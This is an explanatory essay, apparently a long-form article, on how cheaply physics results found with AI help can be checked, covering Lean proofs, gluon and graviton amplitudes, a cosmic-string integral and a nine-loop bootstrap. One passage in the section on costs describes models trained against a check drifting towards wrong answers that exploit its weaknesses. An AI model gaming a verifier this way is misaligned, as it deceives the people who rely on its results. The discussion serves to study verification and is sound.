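# Does theoretical physics offer cheap verification for AI discovery?

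## What makes a discovery cheap to check, and why does it matter for AI?

Theoretical physicists work with mathematics instead of apparatus. They write down theories of matter, forces, space and time, calculate what follows from them, and look for new theories where the old ones fail. They do most of this on paper or on a computer, and they can often test a result there too, by doing the calculation another way or looking for a contradiction. But finding out whether a theory is true of the world takes observations, which may cost a great deal.

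Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have advanced fastest on problems where a computer can quickly and reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. Mathematics is the clearest example, and some people expect theoretical physics to share its advantages. Whether it does depends on what checking a physics result involves, how much effort it takes and how much it leaves uncertain.

### Finding an answer and checking one

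One way to find two whole numbers larger than one that multiply to give 8,051 is to try dividing it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. The first 22 primes fail, and the twenty-third, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Checking this answer takes only one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051. The check is the same whether the pair came from long division, from noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7², or from a guess.

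The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls this gap the asymmetry of verification. Its size varies a lot from task to task. A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Many scientific hypotheses are harder to check than to propose. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it does people good would take years. Wei adds that preparation can widen the gap. A teacher with an answer key can mark a competition problem at a glance, and a programmer with good test cases can judge code without reading it.

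From this Wei draws what he calls verifier's law: the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The reasoning goes through reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a model makes many attempts, something scores each attempt, and the training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. A verifier, meaning a procedure (usually a program) that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, can supply the score. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

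- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely, with little noise;
- the check can rank solutions from better to worse, as well as passing or failing them.

Factoring has the first four and lacks the last, since a wrong answer such as 83 × 96 gets no partial credit. Wei's remedy is to average pass-or-fail verdicts over many problems. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued similarly in a passage reproduced by Simon Willison (2025) that what matters is how much a system can practise. To practise, it must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each.

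"Law" is a strong word for this, because nobody has a unit of verifiability with which to test the proportion. Wei's evidence is that AI systems have so far solved most of the benchmarks people proposed, but he also remarks that a benchmark is unlikely to become popular if it is hard to verify, so the record mostly covers tasks that were easy to check. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, which depends heavily on what counts as solvable. For example, some widely used encryption relies on numbers hundreds of digits long whose factors can be checked in an instant but are supposed to be impossible to find in practice.

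A check's usefulness also depends on how finely it scores attempts. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares successive language models' attempts to reproduce an experiment in code. Graded pass or fail, almost every attempt before GPT-5 fails, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met, out of 14, increases from GPT-3.5 onwards. In 2023 the task would have looked like a poor fit for automatic rewards, mainly because the attempts were too bad for a check to tell apart.

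A verifier can help train a model, but it can also filter guesses during the search for a single unknown answer, which may matter more for discovery. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It handles problems like finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size. Such a system can be wrong nearly every time and still be useful, provided that the check identifies the right attempt.

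### The four parts of cost

"Cheap" can refer to money, elapsed time, experts' hours or the rate of wrong acceptances, and a check can be cheap by one of these measures and expensive by another. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an example. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented his proof in June 1993. Several mathematicians worked intensively to verify it, and after two months a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to close, eventually with Richard Taylor's help. The published proof of 1995 ran to 129 pages. Checking it took little money beyond salaries and no special equipment, but it took months and occupied some of the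 few people able to follow the argument.

Expert hours are often the scarcest of the four. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Daniel Bernstein, 2025) quotes a 2008 benchmark of one week of labour per printed page, or 150 US dollars at an outsourced wage, for formalising textbook mathematics so that a machine can check it. Bernstein himself needed less time, spending a few weeks per paper on the proofs for four papers whose other parts had taken about a year altogether. He estimates a few months each for two further papers, because someone would first have to formalise the background that the proofs rely on. The time needed therefore depends heavily on how much of a field other people have already formalised, which for most of physics is very little.

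A check's rate of wrong acceptances is easy to overlook because it isn't included in the cost of running the check. Suppose a check accepts one wrong answer in a thousand. A referee who reads twenty papers a year would hardly notice, but an AI system that produces a million wrong candidates for each right one would leave a thousand false discoveries alongside the true one, and somebody would have to sort them by hand. Training makes this worse, since a model rewarded for passing a check will drift towards whatever passes, including wrong answers that exploit a weakness in the check. An error rate measured on honest human mistakes then underestimates how often the check accepts the model's wrong answers.

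### What Lean does

Lean gives mathematics an unusually good answer to this problem. It is a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms. Someone first has to formalise the proof, which means rewriting the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean's language, including the obvious steps that a journal article skips.

Lean is reliable because every proof has to pass through one small program. The Lean Language Reference, the system's manual, describes this program as a minimal kernel, and it does nothing except check proofs. Other programs help to write the proofs, but a bug in one of them cannot by itself turn a false statement into a theorem, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The same holds for a language model that writes Lean. Its proofs, like the guessed factors of 8,051, can be checked without trusting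 the method that produced them.

Lean's kernel checks that a statement has a valid proof, but not that the statement means what its author intended, as *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference stresses. Someone who defines "prime" wrongly can prove a valid theorem about the wrong numbers. The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 the release note for *Lean 4.32.2* in The Lean Language Reference disclosed a bug that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept any theorem, and announced the fix. An independently written checker did not have the same bug, which is the reason for running more than one. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to deceive. Where the stakes are high, it recommends its strictest procedure, in which a person writes the statement in a trusted setting and separate checkers then examine the proof. Lean Kernel Arena,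 a public comparison of such checkers, ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept and only later by speed.

Until recently, most mathematicians avoided formalisation because it took so much work. In August 2026 Anthropic's language model, Claude, formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic reports an output of 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces), but gives no price. According to a companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic is describing its own product, but the proof is public and anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check, so nobody has to take the company's word that the proof is correct.

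The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reported that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's formalisation of it. The theorem was already known, but checking it now takes less work, mostly in expert hours. Computational Complexity (2026), a computer science blog, remarked that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves, just as they no longer need to write Python. They still need to judge whether a theorem was worth proving, because a proof checker cannot do this for them.

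### The two questions in physics

A physicist with a new formula can ask whether it follows from the theory and whether the theory describes nature. In the nineteenth century, astronomers used Newton's law of gravity to calculate how the orbit of Mercury should slowly turn. The observed orbit turned slightly faster, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. Rechecking the algebra could not have resolved the discrepancy, because the error was in the theory. Albert Einstein's general relativity later accounted for the difference.

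An internal check tests a result against mathematics, or against a theory whose equations the physicist takes as given for that calculation, and needs no new observation. An external check tests a claim against observations of nature, old or new. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called AI-Descartes that keeps the two separate. It searches for formulas that fit a set of measurements and gives each formula two errors, one against the data and one against what follows from a list of axioms. A formula can have a small error on the data and a large one on the axioms, and the program ranks candidates by both.

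Cornelio and colleagues doubt that training against Lean can spread across the sciences as it has in mathematics. Scientists have no agreed set of axioms for nature (quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity have not been reconciled), and translating an informal problem into a formal one can introduce errors. The lack of axioms is a decisive objection if the aim is to prove that a theory is true of the world, but it matters less if the aim is to show that a result follows from one theory, since the physicist can use that theory's equations as the axioms. But Xingyang Yu (2026) points out in *DualityCert* that many central results of quantum field theory do not come from a fixed set of axioms, and that physicists judge them mainly by whether they are consistent.

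### Some physics vocabulary

Quantum field theory describes particles, such as electrons, as excitations, or ripples, in fields. A field has a value at every point in space and time, just as the air in a room has a temperature at every point. The Standard Model is the quantum field theory that covers the known elementary particles and every known force except gravity. Physicists can rarely solve the equations of such a theory exactly, so they usually work by successive approximations.

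A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same. Moving a whole laboratory a mile east or turning it through a right angle doesn't change the result of an experiment, so these are symmetries of space. Other symmetries act on the fields themselves. With a gauge symmetry, physicists can relabel the fields differently at each point without changing anything an instrument could detect. Symmetries restrict which equations a theory may contain. They also help with checking, because a result that depends on an arbitrary choice of labels must contain a mistake.

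Yang–Mills theory, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published in 1954, is the type of quantum field theory that describes the strong and weak nuclear forces. The strong force binds quarks into protons and neutrons, and the weak force causes some kinds of radioactive decay. The simplest version of the theory is electromagnetism, in which light passes through light almost without effect. But the particles that carry the strong force act strongly on one another, which makes its effects much harder to calculate. Physicists have used Yang–Mills theory for decades without a rigorous mathematical construction of it. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize for one.

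A scattering amplitude is the complex number from which physicists compute the probability of a particular outcome when particles collide. It connects the equations of a quantum field theory with the counts that a particle detector records. Theorists calculate amplitudes at successive levels of approximation, called loop orders. Tree level is the lowest, and each further loop brings the answer closer to the theory's full prediction but requires much more work.

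### Five kinds of check

The simplest way to check a calculation is to repeat it, which takes little effort when a computer does the work. The check is most convincing when the second calculation takes a different route from the first, because two programs that start from the same mistaken formula will agree on the wrong answer.

A necessary condition is a requirement that every correct answer meets, but that some wrong answers may meet too. For example, if two numbers multiply to 8,051, the product of their last digits must end in 1, and the product of their remainders on division by nine must itself leave a remainder of 5 when divided by nine. The correct pair, 83 and 97, passes both tests, but so does the pair 53 and 157, whose product is 8,321. Failing such a test therefore rules an answer out, but passing doesn't prove it right. Yu's DualityCert applies tests of this kind to claims that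 two different quantum field theories describe the same physics at low energies. Each test is an exact computation, fast enough to run thousands of times. A claim that passes gets a certificate stating that the program found no inconsistency among the things it tested, which Yu is careful not to call a proof.

A formal proof in Lean or a similar system is far stronger evidence that a result follows from its assumptions than recomputing the result or checking that it meets necessary conditions. All three are internal checks, so they do not show whether the assumptions hold in nature.

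Comparison with existing data is an external check, and it can still be quick because the measurements have already been made. But many formulas can fit the same points. Cornelio and colleagues raise this concern about symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits data, which can produce plausible laws faster than anyone can separate the meaningful ones from the accidental ones.

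When existing data can't settle whether a claim is true, physicists need a new experiment, which can take anywhere from an afternoon at a laboratory bench to decades of work by thousands of people. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced its discovery in 2012, after building a collider 27 kilometres around in part to look for it.

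## How can a calculation in an accepted theory be checked without an experiment?

Physicists can often check a calculation by computing the same quantity twice, once by a slow, routine method and once from a short formula that somebody has guessed or derived, and comparing the answers. Scattering amplitudes in Yang–Mills theory are very well suited to this check. In early 2026, physicists working with OpenAI used AI models to find new formulas for some of these amplitudes, and the record of that work shows roughly which parts of the checking took little effort.

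### From millions of diagrams to one fraction

The slow method uses Feynman diagrams. Each diagram is a sketch of one way in which the incoming particles could join, split and turn into the outgoing ones. Fixed rules turn each sketch into an algebraic expression, and the sum of the expressions is the amplitude. The work is mechanical, but the number of sketches grows very fast. Take two gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, which collide and produce more gluons. Brandhuber, Plefka and Travaglini (2022), in *The SAGEX Review on Scattering Amplitudes Chapter 1*, give the number of diagrams at tree level:

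| Outgoing gluons | Feynman diagrams |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 220 |
| 5 | 2,485 |
| 6 | 34,300 |
| 7 | 559,405 |
| 8 | 10,525,900 |
| 9 | 224,449,225 |

By hand, the method becomes impractical beyond five particles in total, according to *Unitarity and On-Shell Recursion Methods for Scattering Amplitudes* (2008).

The sum of all these diagrams can nevertheless be very short. A gluon's spin points either along its direction of motion (positive helicity) or against it (negative helicity). In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor looked at amplitudes in which exactly two gluons have negative helicity, counting every gluon as outgoing. If those two are gluons 1 and 2, their formula for n gluons, leaving out a constant in front, is:

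Aₙ = ⟨12⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩ ⋯ ⟨n1⟩)

The symbol ⟨12⟩ is a complex number computed from the momenta of gluons 1 and 2. It is zero when the two move in the same direction, and it shrinks as either loses energy. The formula covers one cyclic ordering of the gluons, and the full amplitude is the sum of the different orderings, weighted by the gluons' charges. For two gluons producing nine, one fraction for each ordering replaces more than 224 million diagrams.

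Parke and Taylor guessed this formula from a pattern. Frits Berends and Walter Giele were the first to prove it, according to *The four-dimensional on-shell three-point amplitude in spinor-helicity formalism and BCFW recursion relations* (2017). So physicists in this field had a habit of guessing first and proving later long before AI, which works only if a guess is easy to test.

### Removing a gluon

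One quick test is the soft limit, in which one gluon's energy goes to zero. A gluon with very little energy barely disturbs the others, so the amplitude must approach the amplitude without that gluon, multiplied by a known factor. If gluon 5 has positive helicity and sits between gluons 4 and 1 in the ordering, the factor is ⟨41⟩/(⟨45⟩⟨51⟩).

The Parke–Taylor formulas for five and four gluons are:

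A₅ = ⟨12⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨45⟩⟨51⟩)

A₄ = ⟨12⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨41⟩)

Multiplying A₄ by the soft factor gives A₅, because the ⟨41⟩ in the numerator cancels the ⟨41⟩ in the denominator and the product ⟨45⟩⟨51⟩ takes its place. The formula passes the test, which took one line of algebra. Brandhuber and colleagues describe a similar test for two gluons that become parallel, and note that physicists use it both to narrow down an unknown amplitude and to check a finished one.

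A wrong formula can also pass this test. Let s₁₂ be the square of the combined momentum of gluons 1 and 2, and s₄₅ the same for gluons 4 and 5. Multiplying the correct A₅ by 1 + s₄₅/s₁₂ gives a wrong formula, but it passes when gluon 5's energy goes to zero, because s₄₅ then goes to zero and the extra factor goes to 1. Taking gluon 3's energy to zero instead would expose the mistake, because conservation of momentum then makes s₄₅ equal to s₁₂ and the answer is twice the correct value. But it isn't hard to invent a correction that disappears whichever gluon loses its energy. The soft limit is a necessary condition, but it only constrains the formula where one gluon has almost no energy.

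### Comparing at random points

A much stronger test is to compute the amplitude from the theory by a separate method and compare the numbers. Berends and Giele supplied a practical method in 1988. Their recursion joins single gluons into small clusters, then joins those into bigger ones, storing each cluster's result for reuse. *Recent developments in perturbative QCD* explains that the clusters join through the three-gluon and four-gluon interactions that Yang–Mills theory allows. The recursion gives the same sum as the Feynman diagrams, but it computes each cluster only once, while the diagrams would repeat the calculation many times. By 2008 a computer could evaluate an amplitude with about 15 particles in a reasonable time, for one chosen set of momenta.

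To test a formula, a physicist picks momenta at random, puts them into both the formula and the recursion, and compares the results. The Parke–Taylor formula is a ratio of two polynomials, and two different ratios of polynomials agree only at exceptional points. The faulty formula above matches the correct one only where s₄₅ is zero, so a single random choice of momenta would almost certainly reveal the error. If the results agree to a dozen digits at many random points, the formula is very unlikely to be wrong, unless the formula and the program share a mistake.

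Calculating the same quantity by independent methods reduces that risk. *Multi-Parton Amplitudes in Gauge Theories* reports that the recursion yielded amplitudes for seven and eight gluons, and that for a different set of processes it matched results Kaoru Hagiwara and Dieter Zeppenfeld had found separately. Physicists later discovered other recursions that assemble the same amplitudes from different pieces, so they can now make the comparison in more than one way.

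However, each numerical comparison covers only one number of gluons. Matching the recursion for every case up to 15 gluons would not show that the formula holds for 16, so establishing it for any number takes a proof. All of this is at tree level. Beyond tree level, general constraints have helped physicists carry one calculation as far as nine loops.

### An amplitude that was supposed to be zero

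The textbook result is that the tree-level amplitude for n gluons, with n at least four, is zero when only one gluon has negative helicity. In rough outline, each gluon has a polarisation vector, which describes how its field oscillates, and gauge symmetry lets physicists choose a reference direction that enters these vectors. With a suitable choice, all the polarisation vectors are perpendicular to each other, so a term in the amplitude can be nonzero only if each one is paired with a momentum. There are n polarisation vectors, but a tree diagram contains at most n − 2 momenta to pair them with, so every term vanishes.

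Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found a gap in this argument. If gluon 1 is the negative one, the clever choice involves dividing by ⟨12⟩, ⟨13⟩ and so on. When these brackets are zero, the choice isn't available and the conclusion no longer follows. The paper calls the case where every such bracket is zero the half-collinear regime.

Momenta also define a second set of brackets, written [12], which must stay non-zero for the result to be interesting. In ordinary spacetime the two sets are complex conjugates (up to a sign), so they vanish together. The first set can vanish without the second only if the momenta are complex, or if spacetime has two dimensions of time and two of space (called Klein space). No collider could therefore produce this configuration to test the formula directly.

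The new amplitudes are of theoretical interest because of a puzzle in self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a simplified version of Yang–Mills theory. Its classical equations have rich solutions, but its tree amplitudes seemed almost trivial, even though the two should contain the same information. The paper says that the new amplitudes are "potentially" the missing part, and that their role in the full theory is still to be understood.

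Before any AI model helped them, three of the physicists, Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger, suspected that these amplitudes existed, according to Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*. Guevara had worked out a very complicated expression for them that nobody could simplify. The group had given it to ChatGPT the previous spring, but the model "just fumbled," Strominger said.

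The physicists calculated the first few cases by hand. After they stripped out standard factors, what remained was a sum of products of signs, each +1 or −1 according to whether some bracket is positive or negative. The sum has one term for three gluons, two for four, eight for five and 32 for six. The group then concentrated on a region in which one gluon comes in and all the others go out. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) credits GPT-5.2 Pro, a model available to the public, with reducing the four hand-computed expressions to short products in this region. From those it proposed a formula for any number of gluons:

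A = product of ½( sg[m, m+1] + sg[1, 2+⋯+m] ) for m = 2, 3, …, n − 1

Here sg means "the sign of", and 2+⋯+m stands for the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. With six gluons, the product has four factors and replaces the 32 terms. Each factor is −1, 0 or 1, so the product is too.

### Proof, checks and a week of reading

Many patterns can fit four cases, so the guessed formula needed a proof. An internal OpenAI version of GPT-5.2, set up to work on one problem for a long time, arrived at the same formula and produced a proof in about 12 hours. OpenAI calls this a formal proof, but the paper contains no Lean code, only a conventional written argument that a person has to read.

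The proof starts from a version of the Berends–Giele recursion adapted to the half-collinear regime. This version sums over all the ways of cutting the list of outgoing gluons into consecutive groups. Any group with two or more gluons multiplies its term by a product of switches, each equal to 1 or 0 depending on the momenta. When all the outgoing gluons have positive energy, an argument about weighted averages shows that at least one switch in each such product is 0. The only term left is therefore the one in which each gluon is its own group. Rewriting the switches in that term as signs gives the proposed formula.

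Guevara and colleagues checked the solution by hand against the recursion and several necessary conditions. One of these, the soft limit, is easy to check for the last gluon. As its momentum goes to zero, momentum conservation turns the last factor of the product into ½(sg[n−1, n] + sg[n, 1]), the factor that the soft theorem requires, and the remaining factors are the formula for one gluon fewer. The formula also has to keep the same value, up to a sign, when the order of the gluons is reversed, and certain sums over different orderings have to cancel. Guevara and colleagues report that the formula meets all these conditions, though none of them is obvious from looking at it. The amplitude also stays the same when the labels rotate, but this is weak evidence because they used that property to extend the formula to the cases where a different gluon is the incoming one.

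Checking the formula at random numerical points would have given weaker evidence here than for the Parke–Taylor formula. The answer has only three possible values, so a wrong formula would often match the recursion by luck. The answer also jumps between values as the momenta cross boundaries, so a formula could be right almost everywhere and wrong in a small region that the random points missed. A proof covers every region and every number of gluons.

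People took much longer to read the proof than the model took to produce it. Harvard reports that the group spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. That is still fast compared with the months mathematicians needed for Wiles's proof. But the group were specialists who had already worked on the problem, and one of them, Alexandru Lupsasca, worked at OpenAI. A reader without that background would presumably have needed longer.

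### Was it new?

None of these tests shows whether the result is new or worth having. OpenAI published comments from two physicists alongside the gluon paper. Nathaniel Craig of the University of California, Santa Barbara, called it "clearly journal-level research" and expected its novelty to inspire further papers. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study said he had been curious about these processes since first encountering them about fifteen years earlier. He had long suspected that computers could automate the fiddly work of finding simple formulas, and he thought this example especially well suited to modern AI tools. OpenAI chose which comments to publish, and the paper thanks Arkani-Hamed for discussions, so neither comment is equivalent to an anonymous referee's report.

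Lupsasca told Harvard that this was the first significant discovery in theoretical physics done by an AI. That seems to give the model too much credit. The physicists set up the problem, supplied the worked cases, and came up with the claim in the paper's title, that the amplitudes are not zero. The models contributed the short formula and its proof. But the physicists had been stuck on that step, and Strominger was unsure whether they would have managed it the next day or never.

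Other specialists have since noted the exception. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) derives the usual result, that tree amplitudes with one negative helicity vanish beyond three particles, then mentions recent work that found non-zero expressions in the half-collinear regime. The two results are consistent because the textbook argument still holds for ordinary momenta.

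### From gluons to gravitons

Three weeks later the same group published a follow-up paper about gravitons, the hypothetical quantum particles of gravity. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that the researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it for the corresponding amplitudes in gravity, and that the model solved the problem and wrote a preliminary draft. The paper itself credits GPT-5.2 Pro and an internal model with a significant role at every stage.

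Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, again work in the half-collinear regime. Their general expression is a sum over networks without closed loops, and for five gravitons it has 44 terms. In a restricted region, where one graviton decays into the others and their momenta satisfy a further ordering condition, it shrinks to this:

([21] + [31] + [41]) × ([32] + [42]) × [43]

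The model derived this result with the directed matrix-tree theorem from graph theory, which turns a sum over such networks into a determinant, a single number computed from a square table of entries. In this region all the entries below the diagonal are zero, so the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, which are the three brackets above. A reader can check the result by multiplying out the brackets and comparing the six terms with the six networks that remain in this region.

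The paper also derives the formula a second way, starting from the three-graviton amplitude and adding gravitons one at a time using an infinite family of symmetries already known from gravity. This derivation assumes that the symmetries act on these amplitudes in the usual way and that the amplitude varies smoothly within the region. The recursion needs neither assumption. The agreement between the two derivations therefore supports the formula somewhat, but it is mainly evidence that the symmetries apply here, which matters more to people trying to understand quantum gravity.

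OpenAI says that much of the time between the two papers went into confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing up, and that generating the conjectures took less time. It doesn't say how many hours each took, and an AI company has an interest in saying that its model worked quickly. But the gluon paper also took 12 hours of computing followed by a week of human work. For these amplitudes, checking and explaining an answer now takes longer than finding it, even though the field has unusually good tests.

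### Building the check into the search

In the gluon work, most of the checking came after the guess. A Google team working on a problem about cosmic strings instead tested every candidate as soon as it appeared. Cosmic strings are hypothetical thread-like defects that might have formed in the early universe. A loop of cosmic string would emit gravitational waves. Interest in the strings has revived because pulsar timing arrays, which use distant pulsars as clocks, have picked up a background of gravitational waves that they might help explain. To predict the strings' contribution, physicists need to know how much power a loop emits at each multiple, N, of its basic frequency.

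For one simple family of loops the answer comes down to an integral over all directions in space:

I(N, α) = ∫ [1 − (−1)ᴺ cos(Nπe₁)] [1 − (−1)ᴺ cos(Nπe₂)] / [(1 − e₁²)(1 − e₂²)] dΩ

Here e₁ and e₂ are the cosines of the angles between the direction of emission and two fixed lines, and α is the angle between the lines. The denominator is zero when e₁ or e₂ is 1 or −1, which makes the integral hard to evaluate both algebraically and numerically. In *Gravitational Radiation Power Spectrum of Garfinkle-Vachaspati Cosmic String Loops* (2024), David Storm and Robert Scherrer found an approximation for large N. They could derive it only for even N, but had numerical evidence that it also held for odd N. They also saw how to get an exact expression, but thought it too cumbersome to be enlightening. Scherrer later tried the problem with GPT-5 and got partial results, as *Early science acceleration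 experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes.

*Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery* (Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2026) describes a system that combined Google's Gemini Deep Think model with a tree search, a program that keeps many approaches open and decides which to extend next. At each step, the model had to write an intermediate formula and a short Python function that computes its value. The system ran the function at random parameter values and compared the output with a high-precision numerical integral. If the values disagreed or the code crashed, the system sent the size of the error or the crash report back to the model, which tried to fix the problem. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) recommends this loop more generally for research with language models.

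The search went through about 600 candidates, and the numerical check rejected over 80 per cent of them. Each time the system found a solution, the researchers told the model not to use that method again, and they collected six methods this way. Three of them expand the integrand in powers and then subtract huge, almost equal numbers, which destroys accuracy as N grows. All six do about equally well up to about N = 15, but one of the power-series methods fails completely at N = 20, so the result of the check depends on which values of N are tested. The check also rejects some correct mathematics, because an exactly true formula can give badly wrong numbers when a computer evaluates it with limited precision.

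The score also did not distinguish a formula from a function that carried out the integral numerically, which would have matched perfectly. The researchers had to address this in their instructions, asking for an elegant closed form and forbidding numerical integration in at least some runs. A numerical test can confirm that a formula gives the right values, but somebody still has to specify what counts as a formula.

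Brenner and colleagues say in their abstract that the AI solved the problem autonomously, but their fuller account qualifies this. The best method from the search expanded the integrand in Gegenbauer polynomials, a family of functions whose natural weighting cancels the troublesome denominator. The result was exact but still contained an infinite sum. A researcher then opened a new session with a larger version of the model, gave it the results so far, and asked it to verify the proofs and look for simplifications. This model found that a factor of 4j + 1 was missing from a denominator in the written derivation of one of the other five methods. After correcting the mistake, it found that the two methods were equivalent and used this to turn the infinite sum into a finite one. Brenner and colleagues call this a handoff between human and AI. The automatic check tested the Python code but not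 the written derivation, so a correct program could accompany a faulty formula.

The researchers also used numerical values to guide the last step, a simple approximation for large N. The model's first version kept only the leading term and didn't match those values well enough, so the researchers asked the model for the next term, and then for a way to sum the resulting series. The final result is a short expression in logarithms that closely follows the exact solution at N = 100 and N = 1,000, with small wobbles at N = 10.

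Brenner and colleagues say they don't claim that the problem has deep significance in theoretical physics. The formula describes what a loop of that shape would emit, so it would be correct even if cosmic strings don't exist. Unlike with many open problems, a computer could already calculate the integral to high precision for any particular N and α, so the search started with the right numbers and only needed to find the formula.

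## Can general constraints alone fix or exclude an answer?

For the gluon formulas and the cosmic-string integral, a slow calculation could supply correct values to compare with a guess. For harder problems, such a calculation may take too long to run even once. Physicists can then sometimes use a bootstrap, which finds or limits an answer by imposing general constraints instead of computing it from the equations of motion. Some bootstraps eliminate candidates until a single answer is left, while others show that no theory with certain properties can exist.

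### An amplitude written as strings of letters

The first kind has gone furthest in planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force. Supersymmetry is a symmetry that relates particles of different spins, and this theory has the most possible in four dimensions without gravity. "Planar" means that physicists keep only the diagrams they can draw on a flat sheet without crossing lines. No known particles obey this theory, but its gluons behave enough like real ones to make it useful for developing methods. Its symmetries completely fix the amplitudes for four and five particles. Dixon and Li (2026) explain in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* that the simplest case that takes real work is six-gluon scattering with two gluons of negative helicity.

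The answer consists of polylogarithms, functions that generalise the logarithm. Physicists record them as sums of strings of letters. Each letter stands for a combination of the gluons' momenta, and each string has a numerical coefficient. For instance, log x × log y becomes xy + yx. A string has two letters per loop, so at nine loops it has 18. The six-gluon amplitude uses nine letters, so about 150 quadrillion strings of that length are possible.

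Most combinations of strings are impossible. The string xy by itself doesn't correspond to any function of two independent variables, because differentiating by x and then y would give a different result from differentiating by y and then x. Physics adds other constraints. Only some letters can come first, because an amplitude can only become singular at energies where the particles could turn into real intermediate ones. Supersymmetry restricts the last letter. The answer must also stay the same under certain relabellings of the gluons, and it must reduce to the five-gluon amplitude when two neighbouring gluons become parallel. Each requirement gives a set of linear equations for the unknown coefficients, so a computer can solve them together.

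### More equations than unknowns

A much smaller problem shows how this catches mistakes. Suppose the answer is a function of the form f(x) = a + bx + cx², and that general arguments supply five facts about it:

| Constraint | Equation |
|---|---|
| f(x) = f(1 − x) | b + c = 0 |
| f is zero at x = 0 | a = 0 |
| the slope at x = 0 is 6 | b = 6 |
| f is 3/2 at x = ½ | a + b/2 + c/4 = 3/2 |
| f is zero at x = 1 | a + b + c = 0 |

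The first three equations give f(x) = 6x − 6x². We have not used the fourth, so it can serve as a check, and the solution passes because f(½) = 3 − 3/2 = 3/2. If someone had mistakenly entered a slope of 5, the solution would have been 5x − 5x². That equals 5/4 at x = ½, not the required 3/2, so the check would have caught the error.

The fifth equation follows from the first two, so it holds for any slope and would not have ruled out a wrong one. A long list of satisfied constraints is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if many of them follow from one another.

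The extra equations also test the candidate's form. Suppose the true value at x = ½ were 2. No function of the form a + bx + cx² would then meet all the constraints, and the physicist would have to allow more terms (adding 8x²(1 − x)² would work). With only the first three equations, the physicist would have found a unique solution and had no sign that it was wrong.

### The nine-loop challenge

By 2023 Lance Dixon of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory and his collaborators had calculated the six-particle amplitude to eight loops. They had been at three loops in 2011, according to Zhang Mengran's 2026 report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*. At a conference in Dixon's honour in June 2026, the physicist Anastasia Volovich proposed the nine-loop calculation as a benchmark for any "AI takeover" of the field.

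Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work on scattering amplitudes, turned this into a public challenge in August. He asked AI companies to solve one of the field's big open problems with an ordinary academic's computing resources, and gave nine loops as an example. He explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) that he wanted a problem that was hard because of the amount of computation. It is hard to predict how difficult a new idea will be to find, but physicists already knew how to do the nine-loop calculation in principle and thought it would take far too much computing power.

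Within weeks, two physicists at Anthropic told von Hippel that Claude had done it. Anthropic paid him for his time on the post about it, which appeared on the company's site. In *It Got to My Field*, on his blog 4gravitons, he says that he asked for a fee roughly in the middle of his usual range for journalism, that Anthropic could only propose light edits, and that he signed nothing. He also says that he hasn't seen the model's logs, so his account of how little help Claude had rests on what Anthropic told him.

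Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, reports in *Some HEP-TH News* that the Anthropic physicists first asked Claude which of the problems it was most likely to be able to tackle. They then gave it a one-sentence description of the nine-loop problem. After that they mostly told it to keep going, once adding that they were going to bed and wanted an update every four to six hours. The model was Fable 5.1, running in Claude Science, a system for scientists. Anthropic released the model to the public on 1 September.

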